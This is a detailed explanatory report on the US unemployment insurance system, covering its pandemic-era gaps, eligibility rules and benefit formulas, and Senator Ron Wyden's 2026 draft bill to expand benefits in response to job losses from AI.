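# Pandemic weaknesses in US unemployment insurance and Ron Wyden's 2026 plan for AI job losses

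## How unemployment insurance works and what the 2026 bill would change

Unemployment insurance (UI) is the joint federal and state system that pays weekly benefits to people in the United States who lose a job through no fault of their own. Created under the Social Security Act of 1935, it aims to replace part of a worker's wages for a limited time and to limit the drop in spending when people lose jobs in a recession. In spring 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic shut much of the economy, weekly applications reached a record high, and Congress added temporary programs to the permanent one. On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft bill called the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. It would set national standards for the state programs and add support for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Wyden argues that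 the system is brittle, that AI may soon test it, and that Congress should repair it before then.

### From layoff to payment

A worker applies for benefits, usually online, by filing an initial claim with the unemployment agency of the state where they worked. They prove their identity, list recent employers and explain why the job ended. The US Department of Labor adds up initial claims from every state each week, and economists watch the total for early signs of recession.

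The agency then adds up what the claimant earned over the base period, the four past calendar quarters that the state examines, using the wage reports that employers file with the state every quarter. The agency uses these records to decide whether the claimant worked enough to qualify and to set the weekly benefit amount. Self-employed people usually don't qualify because no employer has reported wages for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026), they are the largest group of workers outside the regular system.

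The agency also asks the last employer why the job ended. A layoff for lack of work rarely causes a dispute. If the employer says the worker quit or was fired for misconduct, a claims examiner has to hear both sides and issue a decision, which either side can appeal. Employers have a financial reason to contest claims because federal law ties each employer's state tax rate to the benefits its former workers draw, an arrangement known as experience rating.

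To be paid, approved claimants must certify every week or two, online or by telephone, that they are still out of work, able to work and looking for a job, and must report any earnings. Most states pay nothing for the first week. After that, the state pays by bank deposit or debit card from its trust fund, the US Treasury account that holds its employer taxes. If the fund runs out of money, the state must keep paying and borrows from the federal government to do so. The average payment was about $475 a week over the year to February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks.

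### Who sets the rules

Since 1935, Congress has left most decisions about unemployment insurance to the states. The fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands each run a program under their own law, 53 in all. Each decides how heavily to tax employers, who qualifies, how much a claimant gets and for how long. The federal government sets general requirements, such as the broad categories of jobs a state must cover. It also pays for administration and lends to states that run short of money. Federal law sets no minimum weekly benefit or minimum number of weeks, and the 2026 bill is mainly meant to establish both.

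Congress uses a tax to influence state unemployment benefits, because it cannot order a state to pay more. Under the Federal Unemployment Tax Act (FUTA), an employer owes the federal government 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, or $420. If the state's unemployment law meets the federal conditions, the employer gets a credit of 5.4 percentage points, worth $378, and pays $42.

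If the Secretary of Labor finds that a state's law doesn't meet federal requirements, or that the state doesn't follow its own law, the state's employers lose the credit and their federal unemployment tax rises tenfold. In a state with five million covered workers, that would cost employers almost $1.9 billion a year. The state could also lose the federal grants that pay for its agency's staff and computers. The threat of these losses has generally been enough to keep states in compliance.

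The same arrangement explains why every state has a program. Before 1935, a state that taxed its employers to fund unemployment benefits put them at a disadvantage against competitors in neighboring states. The federal tax applied to employers in every state, so a state gained nothing by going without a program. All the states had passed unemployment insurance laws by 1937.

Section 3304(a) of the Internal Revenue Code lists the conditions for the credit, and the 2026 bill would add to that list. The first five sections of the U.S. Senate draft of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* all add numbered paragraphs to it, starting with a rule that regular benefits must last at least 26 weeks. States would have until January 1, 2028, at the latest, to meet the standards on duration, benefit amount and part-time work. That deadline is tight for states such as Texas, whose legislature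 meets in regular session only in the first half of odd-numbered years. If Congress passed the bill in the fall of 2027, Texas would need a special session to comply on time.

The FUTA credit is much better suited to enforcing rules that states can write into law than to improving how well their agencies perform. A state can adopt a 26-week rule quickly, but it can't get a working computer system just by passing a law. Taking the whole credit away from every employer because an agency answers its phones slowly would also be disproportionate.

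### The 2020 surge and the emergency programs

Before the shutdowns of March 2020, about 211,000 people a week filed initial claims. Weekly claims then rose to 6.6 million, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group that has since endorsed Wyden's bill. The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982.

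Too few people qualified for regular unemployment insurance, and its benefits ended too soon and replaced too little of a lost wage. In the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act of March 27, 2020, Congress created a separate temporary program to address each problem.

- Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) paid self-employed people, gig workers and others outside regular insurance.
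- Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation gave additional weeks to people who had used up their other benefits.
- The federal weekly supplement, officially Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation, added a flat $600 to every weekly benefit. Evermore writes that Congress meant it to bring the typical claimant close to full wage replacement.

The supplement made up about two-thirds of the roughly $660 billion that the three programs paid out. It was also the first to stop. The last $600 payments covered the week ending July 25, 2020, when unemployment was still around 10 percent, and Congress took five months to agree on a replacement.

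President Trump tried to fill the gap on August 8 with an executive memorandum that used disaster relief funds to create Lost Wages Assistance. It offered $300 a week in federal money and asked states to add $100, which most did not have. The administration then let states count the regular benefits they were already paying as their share. According to Evermore, fewer than half the states had the program running when its money ran out in early September. The program covered six weeks of unemployment.

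PUA and the additional weeks of benefits nearly lapsed at the end of 2020. Trump signed an extension on December 27, too late for many states to reprogram their systems without interrupting payments. The new law restored the supplement at $300 a week and continued the other two programs into March 2021. It also created a small fourth program that paid $100 a week to people with both wages and self-employment income, though some states never set it up. The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 then extended all four programs to September.

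Montana announced on May 4, 2021, that it would end the pandemic benefits early, and other Republican-led states followed. In the rest of the country, the programs expired on September 4, 2021.

Evermore considers the programs a remarkable success despite all this, and credits them, along with other pandemic aid, for the short recession. She puts the total at 53 million people and $850 billion, which is more than the three programs combined and presumably includes regular benefits. She argues for permanent reform because of how Congress delivered the money. The dates support at least one part of her argument, that the size and length of the aid depended more on negotiations in Washington than on the number of people out of work. A permanent program with automatic rules would not have that weakness.

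### The five titles of the 2026 bill

Wyden's bill would make much of the 2020 response permanent. The table pairs each emergency program with the most similar provision in the bill. The dollar totals come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Gap in regular insurance | CARES Act program | Total paid | Nearest counterpart in the 2026 bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-employed people and others do not qualify | PUA | $131.8 billion | Jobseeker Allowance (Title IV) |
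| Benefits end too soon | Additional weeks | $85.3 billion | Longer Extended Benefits with new triggers (Title II) |
| Benefits replace too little of the wage | Federal weekly supplement | $443.6 billion | Higher benefit floors and an emergency enhancement (Title I) |

Title I is the longest, with nineteen sections on regular benefits. Besides the 26-week floor, it would raise the weekly benefit amount and the state maximum, and end the unpaid first week. Most of the other sections concern eligibility. They cover part-time workers, people who leave a job for good cause, victims of violence or harassment, some students, school employees, workers in labor disputes, and the definition of an employee. Two sections deal with existing alternatives to ordinary benefits. Self-employment assistance supports claimants while they start a business, and short-time compensation pays part of a benefit to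 workers whose employer cuts hours instead of jobs.

Title II would overhaul Extended Benefits, the permanent program that adds weeks of benefits when unemployment in a state is high. The federal government would pay the whole cost instead of half, and new triggers would determine when the extra weeks begin. The 52 weeks of benefits highlighted in the press come from this part of the bill.

Title III contains the provisions most closely related to AI. It would create Transition Wages, which would pay displaced workers while they retrain, and a pilot scholarship program. Title IV would create the Jobseeker Allowance, a federal weekly payment for unemployed people whom regular insurance does not cover or barely covers. Title V is a single section on how unemployment benefits count toward the earned income tax credit, which supplements the pay of low-wage workers.

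None of the section headings mentions computer systems, agency staffing, identity checks or fraud, though these caused some of the worst problems in 2020. The headings also don't mention the taxes that fund the state trust funds. On the same day, Wyden released a separate draft that would tax data center operators to help pay for worker assistance.

Democratic senators Michael Bennet of Colorado, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Chuck Schumer of New York, the party's Senate leader, also sponsor the bill. The Senate Finance Committee's release, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), lists endorsements from three advocacy or policy groups: the National Employment Law Project, the Economic Security Project and Employ America. It names no Republican or House sponsors.

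Wyden says the bill is needed now because Americans fear losing their jobs to AI and the support that should protect them is "brittle and out of date." He describes it as a first step, not a full answer to AI. That seems right, since most of the bill isn't specific to AI. Titles I and II would help a worker whose restaurant closes as much as a programmer whose employer replaces her with software. Most of their provisions also predate the current worry about AI.

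### Earlier versions since 2021

Wyden, then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, published the first version with Bennet on April 14, 2021, while the emergency programs were still paying benefits. According to the committee's *Wyden, Bennet Unveil Unemployment Insurance Overhaul* (2021), the draft already contained 26 weeks of benefits in every state, 75 percent wage replacement, pay for the first week, coverage of part-time workers, automatic extra weeks in recessions and a Jobseeker Allowance of $250 a week. It also included financing principles, which the 2026 bill leaves out. The senators wanted to lower the FUTA rate, apply it to more than the first $7,000 of pay, and require states to keep their trust funds solvent.

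Arkansas Online's *Senators float jobless system revamp* reported that the senators hoped to attach the plan to President Biden's social spending package, later called Build Back Better. It also reported the usual Republican objection that larger benefits discourage people from going back to work. The package offered a way around Republican opposition because Democrats planned to pass it under budget rules that require only a simple majority in the Senate.

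House Democrats left unemployment insurance out of their first version of the package. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning research group, urged Congress to correct the omission in the final law. On September 27, 2021, Wyden, Bennet and Sherrod Brown of Ohio offered a much smaller bill. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Brown Introduce Bill to Provide Down Payment on Unemployment Insurance* (2021) described it as designed to fit the package. The bill kept the 26 weeks of benefits and the coverage of part-time workers, but dropped the higher benefits and the Jobseeker Allowance. It would have stopped states from judging eligibility on old wage records alone. The plan also still covered administration at this stage, as the bill would have required states to accept online applications, make them work on mobile phones and offer them in several languages.

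NBC San Diego reported that the three senators intended to add their bill to the package. In December, Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia said he would not vote for Build Back Better (Wingrove and Jacobs, *U.S. growth in jeopardy after Manchin says he won't vote*, 2021). Democrats had fifty senators and needed all of them. The smaller bill never left the Finance Committee, according to LegiScan's *Unemployment Insurance Improvement Act* (2021).

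Wyden and Bennet revived the full plan on October 26, 2023, as the Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act, and Representative Don Beyer of Virginia sponsored it in the House. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) lists much the same provisions as the 2021 draft, along with support for the bill from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and more than a hundred other organizations. Republicans controlled the House by then, and the bill did not advance.

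The three sponsors reintroduced the bill under the same title on July 16, 2025, as S. 2312, and the 2026 bill builds on this version. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Wyden, Beyer Reintroduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2025) lists five more senators as supporters, four Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. By then, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Congress.wiki (2025) shows no progress on the bill after the day it was introduced.

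Only the 2021 failure has a well-documented cause, and it had little to do with unemployment insurance. The reform depended on a much larger package, which failed because it lost a vote it needed to pass. The 2023 and 2025 bills most likely failed because they lacked Republican support. They needed Republican votes to pass, but none had a Republican sponsor.

Congress has since taken a different approach. The budget law of July 2025 barred certain federal unemployment benefits for people who earned more than $1 million in the preceding year. The House has passed two bills, in March 2025 and June 2026, that would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to pursue pandemic unemployment fraud.

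### Where the draft stands

Press accounts differ on whether Wyden has introduced the 2026 bill. CBS News reported that he introduced it on October 23 (*As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). Blake's Newsweek article, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026), opens with the same account but later calls the proposals draft legislation. The Senate Finance Committee consistently calls the bill draft legislation.

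The text probably explains the confusion. It opens with the standard wording that Wyden "introduced the following bill" and that the Senate read it twice and referred it to a committee, but the spaces for the bill number, date and committee name are blank. A formally introduced bill has a number, so the text Wyden released in October appears to be a draft bill.

The distinction has limited importance because the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed by then lapses, including S. 2312. For the new bill to advance after that, Wyden or another member would have to introduce it in the next Congress. The November midterm elections did not change control of the Senate for the rest of this Congress. In mid-November, Republicans blocked a vote on another Wyden proposal, a ban on data centers on public lands, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP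 for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026).

The bill looks unlikely to pass in anything like its present form before 2029, even if Democrats win a majority in the next Senate. A majority would probably give them back control of the Finance Committee, and so get the bill a hearing, but most bills then need sixty votes to reach a final vote in the Senate. The budget procedure used in 2021 avoids that requirement, but any law would still need either the signature of President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Parts of the bill might have a better chance, particularly if unemployment rises sharply and Congress needs legislative text quickly.

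The plan also faces opposition on substance. In May 2026, months before the release, The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reported that Wyden was preparing a bill. *Dem policymakers plan to exploit AI job fears*, a reply from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, objected that Democrats wanted to create new programs instead of reforming old ones, and that one of the new programs resembled a pandemic program full of fraud. It added that unemployment remained low and that nobody knew how many jobs AI would eliminate.

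The Times article also quoted Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the libertarian-leaning Mercatus Center, who agrees with part of Wyden's diagnosis. She thinks the benefit system assumes a tie to a single employer that more workers may lack in future. But she favors a different solution, in which the states would develop benefits that workers can carry between jobs and some form of unemployment benefit for contractors.

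### The claim that the system remains unrepaired

The bill rests on the claim that the problems of 2020 remain largely unfixed. Evermore writes that unemployment systems are still unprepared for mass displacement from any cause. The Century Foundation's *Our Unemployment System Needs Modernizing. Trump Is Doing the Opposite* made a similar case five years after the pandemic began. Beyer said in 2023 that the country was as unprepared as before the pandemic. All three have campaigned for the reform. Somewhat more independent support comes from the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress. Wyden cited several of its reports in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Statement on GAO Reports on Unemployment Insurance* and said that emergency aid had "papered over deep problems." But he issued that statement before 2025, while he still chaired the committee, so it cannot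 establish the current state of the system.

The claim also covers eligibility, benefit amounts, duration, payment, fraud control and financing, which need separate tests because it may be true of some and not others. At first sight, it looks sound on the federal rules. The emergency programs expired, the bills that would have replaced them died, and any improvement since has had to come from individual states. The claim is harder to judge on payment systems and fraud control, because Congress provided $2 billion for them in 2021 and later took back part of the money. It looks weakest on state finances. Of the 19 jurisdictions that owed the federal government money for benefits in the fall of 2020, only California still did in mid-2026.

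## Who qualifies for benefits

To receive regular benefits, a claimant must have worked in a job that the state program covers, earned enough in the base period, and lost the job for a reason the state accepts. The claimant must also be available for new work. These tests suit someone who worked full time for one employer for a year or more and then lost the job because business was slow. Many other unemployed people fail at least one.

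### The four tests

Most employees are in covered employment, meaning that their employer reports their wages to the state and pays unemployment tax on them. Independent contractors are not covered, and companies treat most gig workers, such as ride-hailing drivers, as contractors. Some of these workers should legally count as employees, but if the company has never reported their pay, the state agency finds no wages on record and has to investigate the working relationship before it can pay them benefits. Some student jobs, such as work for the student's own university, are also not covered.

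Each state sets its own minimum for base-period earnings, and many also require earnings in at least two of the four quarters. These rules exclude people who started work recently and people returning after an illness or time at home with a child. The dollar minimum is also harder for low-paid workers to meet, because someone who earns $10 an hour has to work four times as many hours as someone who earns $40.

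The third test is how the job ended. Workers who quit get no benefits unless they had what state law calls good cause, and many states accept few causes unrelated to the job or employer. In those states, a worker who quits because her child care provider closed may not qualify, even if she could start another job with different hours the next day.

The fourth test is availability for work, which some states define as looking for full-time work. In those states, a cashier who has worked 24 hours a week for years can fail if she wants another job with the same hours, even though her employer paid unemployment tax on her wages throughout.

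### A worker whom the standard base period misses

The standard base period is the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, so it leaves out the quarter in which the worker files and the one before. The delay gave employers time to report wages and agencies time to record them, which mattered more when both used paper.

Suppose a graduate starts her first job on January 5, 2026, at $700 a week, and her employer lays her off on May 1. She has worked for 17 weeks and earned $11,900, about $8,700 of it by the end of March. When she files in early May, the last five completed quarters run from January 2025 through March 2026. The state uses the first four, which cover 2025, when she was still a student. She earned nothing in that base period, so the state denies her claim.

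Most states already offer people in her position an alternative base period, the four most recently completed quarters. Hers would run from April 2025 through March 2026 and include the $8,700. She could still fail to qualify in a state that requires earnings in two quarters, because she earned all of that money in one.

Her other option is to wait until July, when the standard base period will include January through March, or until October if she needs earnings in two quarters. Either way, she goes without benefits for at least two months because of when she was hired rather than how much she worked.

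### How many unemployed people receive benefits

The recipiency rate is the share of unemployed people who receive unemployment insurance. The national rate is well below half in ordinary years, and the rate in the most generous states is several times the rate in the strictest. Eligibility rules explain only part of this difference. A state that pays for 12 weeks will have a lower rate than one that pays for 26, even if both approve the same claims, because its claimants run out of benefits sooner.

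The rate can be low even if states approve most claims, because the official count of unemployed people includes those who never apply, those looking for a first job, those who quit and those who have used up their benefits. In Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys in 2018 and 2022, most unemployed people who had worked in the past year had not applied for benefits, most commonly because they thought they were ineligible. Many were probably right, but the surveys could not check their eligibility under state law, so some may have missed benefits they could have received.

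New eligibility rules would do little for people who already qualify but don't know it, though simpler rules might make it easier for them to tell. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published two days before Wyden released his bill, recommends expanding eligibility and standardizing it across states. It also recommends designing the delivery of benefits around workers' needs, which more directly addresses the problem of people who never apply.

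### What Pandemic Unemployment Assistance showed

PUA waived the first two tests for people who were out of work for certain pandemic-related reasons. It covered the self-employed and workers who had earned too little in the base period. Applicants largely self-certified that they were eligible, which let states pay people with no wage records but also left the program open to fraud.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people PUA reached. The Labor Department published weekly totals, but these counted weeks claimed, not individuals. Someone who claimed ten past weeks at once could appear in the totals ten times. The Government Accountability Office warned in November 2020 that the figures did not accurately show how many people were claiming benefits. Claims filed in stolen names inflated the totals further.

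PUA paid roughly 6 to 9 million people in an average week, if the average payment was between $200 and $300 a week before the federal weekly supplement. At that rate, the $131.8 billion it paid out covered between 440 million and 660 million weekly payments over the 75 weeks from the start of April 2020 to early September 2021. The estimate includes fraudulent claims. The total number of people who received PUA at some point must be higher, since claimants came and went.

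PUA claimants were clearly a large share of everyone on benefits, but the same flaws in the data rule out a precise percentage. Spending is a better measure of the program's scale. PUA cost about 50% more than the program that gave extra weeks to people who had used up their benefits, which suggests that narrow eligibility was at least as big a gap as short duration.

States had no wage records for most of the people they paid under the program, and many began by paying everyone the program's minimum, which was half of the state's average regular benefit. Some claimants could later submit tax documents to get more.

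With PUA gone, a self-employed person who loses all their work in 2026 is generally in the same position as in 2019.

### How the bill would change the tests

The 2026 bill would keep all four tests but make them easier to pass. The rules on part-time work and the base period in the U.S. Senate draft match those in the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). Both bills also cover minimum earnings, employee status and reasons for quitting. The 2025 bill gives specific terms for these, but Wyden may have changed some of them in the new draft.

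The bill would require every state to count the most recently completed quarter, either for all claimants or only for those who do not qualify under the standard base period. States would also have to add at least four earlier quarters, for a total of at least two years of earnings, for people who earned too little because of illness, injury, disability, or unpaid or low-paid leave for medical, parental or caregiving reasons.

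Under the 2025 bill, states could not deny benefits to an otherwise eligible worker who earned at least $1,000 in the best quarter of the base period and at least $1,500 in the whole period. States could set lower thresholds. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, $1,500 is about 207 hours of work, or a little over five weeks full-time.

The graduate laid off in May needs both changes to be sure of qualifying in every state. The alternative base period would count the $8,700 she earned, and under the minimum earnings rule, a state could not reject her for earning it all in one quarter.

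#### The ABC test

Many states already use some version of the ABC test to decide whether a worker is an employee for unemployment insurance. The 2025 bill would require it everywhere. A state would have to treat the worker as an employee unless all three of these conditions hold:

- A: The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- B: The work falls outside the usual course of the company's business.
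- C: The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A self-employed plumber who repairs a bakery's pipes would normally meet all three conditions and remain a contractor. A freelance baker who makes the bakery's bread would fail condition B. Most ride-hailing drivers would probably become employees for the same reason, although the companies have long argued that they provide technology rather than transportation.

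Companies would then have to report these workers' earnings and pay unemployment tax on them. Workers might not benefit right away, since a newly covered driver could have no reported wages in the base period.

The test would help freelancers with many clients much less. Under the bill's rules on partial unemployment, a worker who still has some income can claim benefits for a week only if they earn less than their weekly benefit amount. A designer who loses one of five clients would usually still earn too much to qualify.

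#### Reasons for leaving

States could not disqualify someone who left a job for a "compelling reason" under the 2025 bill. The Secretary of Labor would define the term, but the definition would have to include:

- the illness or disability of a family member
- a move to accompany a spouse whose job has moved beyond commuting distance
- the relocation of the worker's own workplace beyond commuting distance
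- the loss of child care, if the worker cannot reasonably arrange an alternative
- an unusual risk to the worker's health or safety
- a reasonable belief that the employer broke the law on matters such as wages, working conditions, harassment or discrimination

The definition of family includes siblings, grandparents and in-laws, as well as unrelated people who have an equivalent relationship with the worker. States could add reasons of their own.

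A separate section would protect people who leave a job because of domestic violence, sexual assault, stalking or harassment, including when the victim is a family or household member. A sworn statement with identification, along with a declaration that this was why they left, would be enough, and they would not need a police report.

The 2025 bill would also cover some job losses that states may treat as voluntary. The end of a temporary assignment would count as a layoff, whether or not the worker contacted the staffing agency afterward. People out of work because of a labor dispute could qualify if their employer locked them out or broke the labor contract or the law, or if they neither took part in the dispute nor had a direct interest in it. The National Employment Law Project's brief *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* lists these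 expansions among the bill's main benefits.

#### Part-time work

Under Wyden's plan, states could no longer reject claimants just because they want part-time work. Claimants would have to seek at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours in the base period, whichever is less. A cashier who worked 24 hours a week would need to look for only 12. Someone who worked 40 hours could look for a 20-hour job and still qualify, so the rule also covers people who want to cut their hours.

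### The Jobseeker Allowance

Even with these changes, regular insurance would exclude people who are truly self-employed and people who have never had a job. The Jobseeker Allowance is mainly for them.

Wyden and Bennet's first draft, in 2021, set the allowance at $250 a week. The 2023 bill kept that amount (Senate Finance Committee, 2023), as did the 2025 bill, whose U.S. Senate text adds increases for inflation from 2028. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) and Blake both describe the allowance in the new bill without giving an amount. If it is still $250, it buys less than it did in April 2021, because prices have risen by more than a fifth since then.

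Under the 2025 bill, applicants would have to be unemployed or partly employed, able to work at least eight hours a week, and looking for work. Self-employed people could meet the search requirement by taking steps to restart their business. Applicants would also have to be at least 19 or have a high school diploma, with an exception for 18-year-olds in foster care. Their income in the previous tax year could not exceed the maximum earnings subject to Social Security tax, which is $184,500 in 2026. This limit would not apply if, in the past six months, they had separated from a spouse or someone else in their household had lost a job or died.

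Applicants would not need past earnings, so the allowance would be broader than PUA, which generally required a job, a business or at least a job offer that the pandemic had disrupted. New graduates could claim it if they can't find a first job, including when AI is the reason employers don't hire them.

For people with low regular benefits, the allowance would act as a national minimum. Someone who barely met the $1,000 earnings threshold would get a regular benefit of about $58 a week under the bill's formula, and the allowance would add $192. The minimum earnings rule would therefore barely change that person's total payment, but it would shift part of the cost from the federal government to the state trust fund.

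Senator Bennet's office says in its *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) that most recipients would qualify for 26 weeks of payments. The legal limit is set in dollars, and each person's account would hold 26 times the full weekly allowance, or $6,500. People available for work less than 20 hours a week would receive half the allowance, so their account could last 52 weeks. The account would also grow when unemployment is high.

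The allowance could rise well above $250 in a severe downturn. When unemployment reached 7.5 percent, people who had earned at least $10,000 in the previous tax year could receive 1.4 percent of those earnings each week, up to two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. A contractor who had earned $40,000 would get $560 a week, or about 73 percent of past income. Bennet's office says this increase is for people with a history of self-employment, but the bill's definition of earnings also includes ordinary wages.

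### The case against the changes

Cost is an obvious objection. Paying the full allowance of $250 a week to a million people for a year would cost the federal government $13 billion. Several million unemployed people get no regular benefits even in good years, so the allowance could cost tens of billions of dollars a year without a recession. The money would come from general revenue, with no fixed limit. Neither self-employed recipients nor the companies that hire contractors would have paid an unemployment tax toward it.

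Supporters can reply that the government will probably pay much of this cost in a crisis anyway, as it did through PUA. That is a good argument for having a program ready for emergencies, but a weaker one for paying the allowance when jobs are plentiful. Paying it then would have to be justified by recipients' needs.

The allowance could also weaken incentives to work. The 2025 bill does not make eligibility for it depend on why the last job ended, so someone who quit without good cause could be refused regular benefits and still receive $250 a week, unless the Secretary of Labor added a rule against it. Some very low-paid workers would also get more from the allowance than they earned before, such as someone who earned $200 a week by working 20 hours at $10 an hour.

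The earnings rules create another problem. Recipients who find part-time work could keep their full allowance while earning up to a quarter of that amount, and would then lose 75 cents of the allowance for each further dollar they earned. They would apparently lose the rest once they earned more than the full allowance. The table shows the effect for someone with no regular benefits.

| Weekly earnings | Allowance | Total income |
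| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $250 | $250 |
| $62 | $250 | $312 |
| $150 | $184 | $334 |
| $250 | $109 | $359 |
| $260 | $0 | $260 |

A recipient whose earnings rose from $250 to $260 would end up $99 poorer, and would have to earn about $359 to be as well off as before. Congress could fix this by gradually reducing the allowance to zero.

The wider incentive problem is harder to remove, though several limits should reduce it. The allowance is only about half the average regular payment, most people could draw it for no more than 26 weeks, and anyone who refused a suitable job would lose it. The effect of these limits would depend on whether agencies can check that millions of people are really looking for work. This is the strongest ground for the American Enterprise Institute's objection that one of the new programs resembles PUA, which has a record of fraud.

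Employers could object to the longer list of reasons for quitting. A company has no control over whether an employee's spouse takes a job in another city, but it could face a higher tax rate if the state charges the resulting benefits to its account. States can avoid this by spreading these costs across all employers, as many already do for some kinds of claims. Some of the reasons, especially the loss of child care, would also be hard to verify. Requiring stricter proof would stop some false claims but also exclude people who left for real emergencies and have no documents.

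The ABC test is likely to meet the most organized resistance. Companies that depend on contractors would have to pay unemployment tax on those workers' earnings, and some might hire fewer of them. Many contractors also prefer to stay independent. California applied the test to much of its employment law in 2020, and the legislature exempted dozens of occupations within the year. Ride-hailing and delivery companies funded a ballot measure to exempt app-based drivers, and voters approved it that November.

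The 2025 bill is narrower than California's law because it would apply the test only to unemployment insurance, so it would not give drivers a minimum wage or overtime pay. For each driver it pays at least $7,000 a year, a company would normally owe $42 in federal tax, plus its experience-rated state tax. Large job losses among drivers are therefore less likely than if the bill changed their status under every law.

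The objection is stronger for freelancers who work for many businesses in their own field. A writer who sells articles to twenty magazines would fail condition B with each of them, and the 2025 bill has no exemption for her. Each magazine might have to report her earnings and pay tax on them, but she could rarely claim benefits because losing one client would leave her with most of her income. The Jobseeker Allowance or the contractor benefits that Palagashvili wants states to develop would suit people like her better.

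Dropping the ABC test but keeping the allowance would let companies that wrongly treat employees as contractors go on avoiding unemployment tax, and the federal government would pay the benefits when those workers lost their jobs.

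## How much of a lost wage is replaced

A worker who qualifies receives a weekly benefit based on past wages, up to a maximum that each state sets. Under a traditional standard dating from soon after 1935, a state should replace at least half of a worker's weekly wage for six months, and its maximum should be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance (NASI, 2020). Congress never put this standard into federal law. Most state formulas come close to replacing half of wages, but the maximums are usually below the recommended level. In July 2023, only one state and one other jurisdiction had a maximum above it, according to NASI's *Benefit Adequacy and Recipiency Report* (2023).

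### Formulas and maximums

Most states base the weekly benefit on the one or two quarters of the base period in which the claimant earned the most. Mississippi divides the wages from the best quarter by 26. A quarter has 13 weeks, so the result is half of the average weekly wage. Washington State pays 3.85 percent of the average of the two best quarters, which also comes to half. A few states use wages from the whole year. Oregon pays 1.25 percent of annual wages, or 65 percent of the weekly wage for someone with steady pay.

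States' maximum weekly benefits differ far more than their formulas. Mississippi has the lowest maximum in the country, at $235, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026). Washington's maximum rose to $1,208 in July 2026, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *New average annual wage estimates adjust unemployment insurance and paid leave benefits*. Washington's minimum is now $383, so its smallest full benefit is normally well above Mississippi's largest.

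A Mississippi worker reaches the maximum weekly benefit at a wage of $470 a week, or about $24,400 a year, and a Washington worker reaches it at about $125,500 a year. Above those wages, the benefit stays the same, so the replacement rate falls as pay rises. Florida's maximum has been $275 a week since 1998, while prices have roughly doubled. It would reduce the benefit by a few dollars a week even for someone who worked full time at the state's 2025 minimum wage of $14 an hour.

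According to U.S. Department of Labor figures for the year to March 2026, the average benefit was $307 in Tennessee, where the maximum is $325, and $346 in Wisconsin, where the maximum is $370. Averages this close to the maximum mean that most claimants in those states are at or near it. The average was $751 in Washington, and the national average is about $475.

New York raised its maximum weekly benefit from $504 to $869 in October 2025. According to Littler Mendelson's *New York State Drastically Increases the Maximum Weekly Unemployment Insurance Benefit*, 27 percent of recipients would get the new maximum and another 28 percent would get a smaller increase, so the old limit had been holding down benefits for more than half of recipients.

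The U.S. Department of Labor calculates replacement rates by dividing the weekly benefit by 40 times the claimant's usual hourly wage. Its *UI Replacement Rates Report* gives two versions: the average of individual rates, and the average benefit divided by the average wage. In Tennessee, they were 37 and 32 percent in 2019 (U.S. Department of Labor, *UI replacement rates*, 2021). High earners count for more in the second figure, and the cap on weekly benefits lowers their replacement rates the most. Louisiana's average individual rate was 34 percent and Alaska's was 31 percent. Both versions understate the rate for part-time workers because they assume a 40-hour week.

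Some states have raised their maximums since the pandemic. Virginia's rose from $430 to $478 in July 2026, according to the Virginia Employment Commission's *Virginia Unemployment Benefits Increasing in July* (2026). Michigan's will rise from $530 to $614 in January 2027 and follow consumer prices from 2028, according to Thomas & Company's *Industry News & Updates* (2026). Iowa ties its maximum to the state's average wage. The maximum is 53 percent of that wage for a claimant with no dependents and 65 percent, slightly below the two-thirds standard, for one with four or more (Iowa Workforce Development, 2026).

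### Why Congress paid a flat $600

Wyden, who negotiated the CARES Act's unemployment provisions for Senate Democrats, favored full wage replacement. Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia objected that many states' old computers could not calculate a different supplement for each worker. The states already based regular benefits on wages, but many would have needed months to add a second wage calculation to decades-old programs. Any state could add the same amount to every payment much sooner.

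The negotiators chose $600 because the average claimant had earned about $970 a week and would receive about $370 in regular benefits. With the $600 added, benefits matched the average worker's lost wage, but they exceeded the lost wages of most people who had earned less than average and fell short for many who had earned more.

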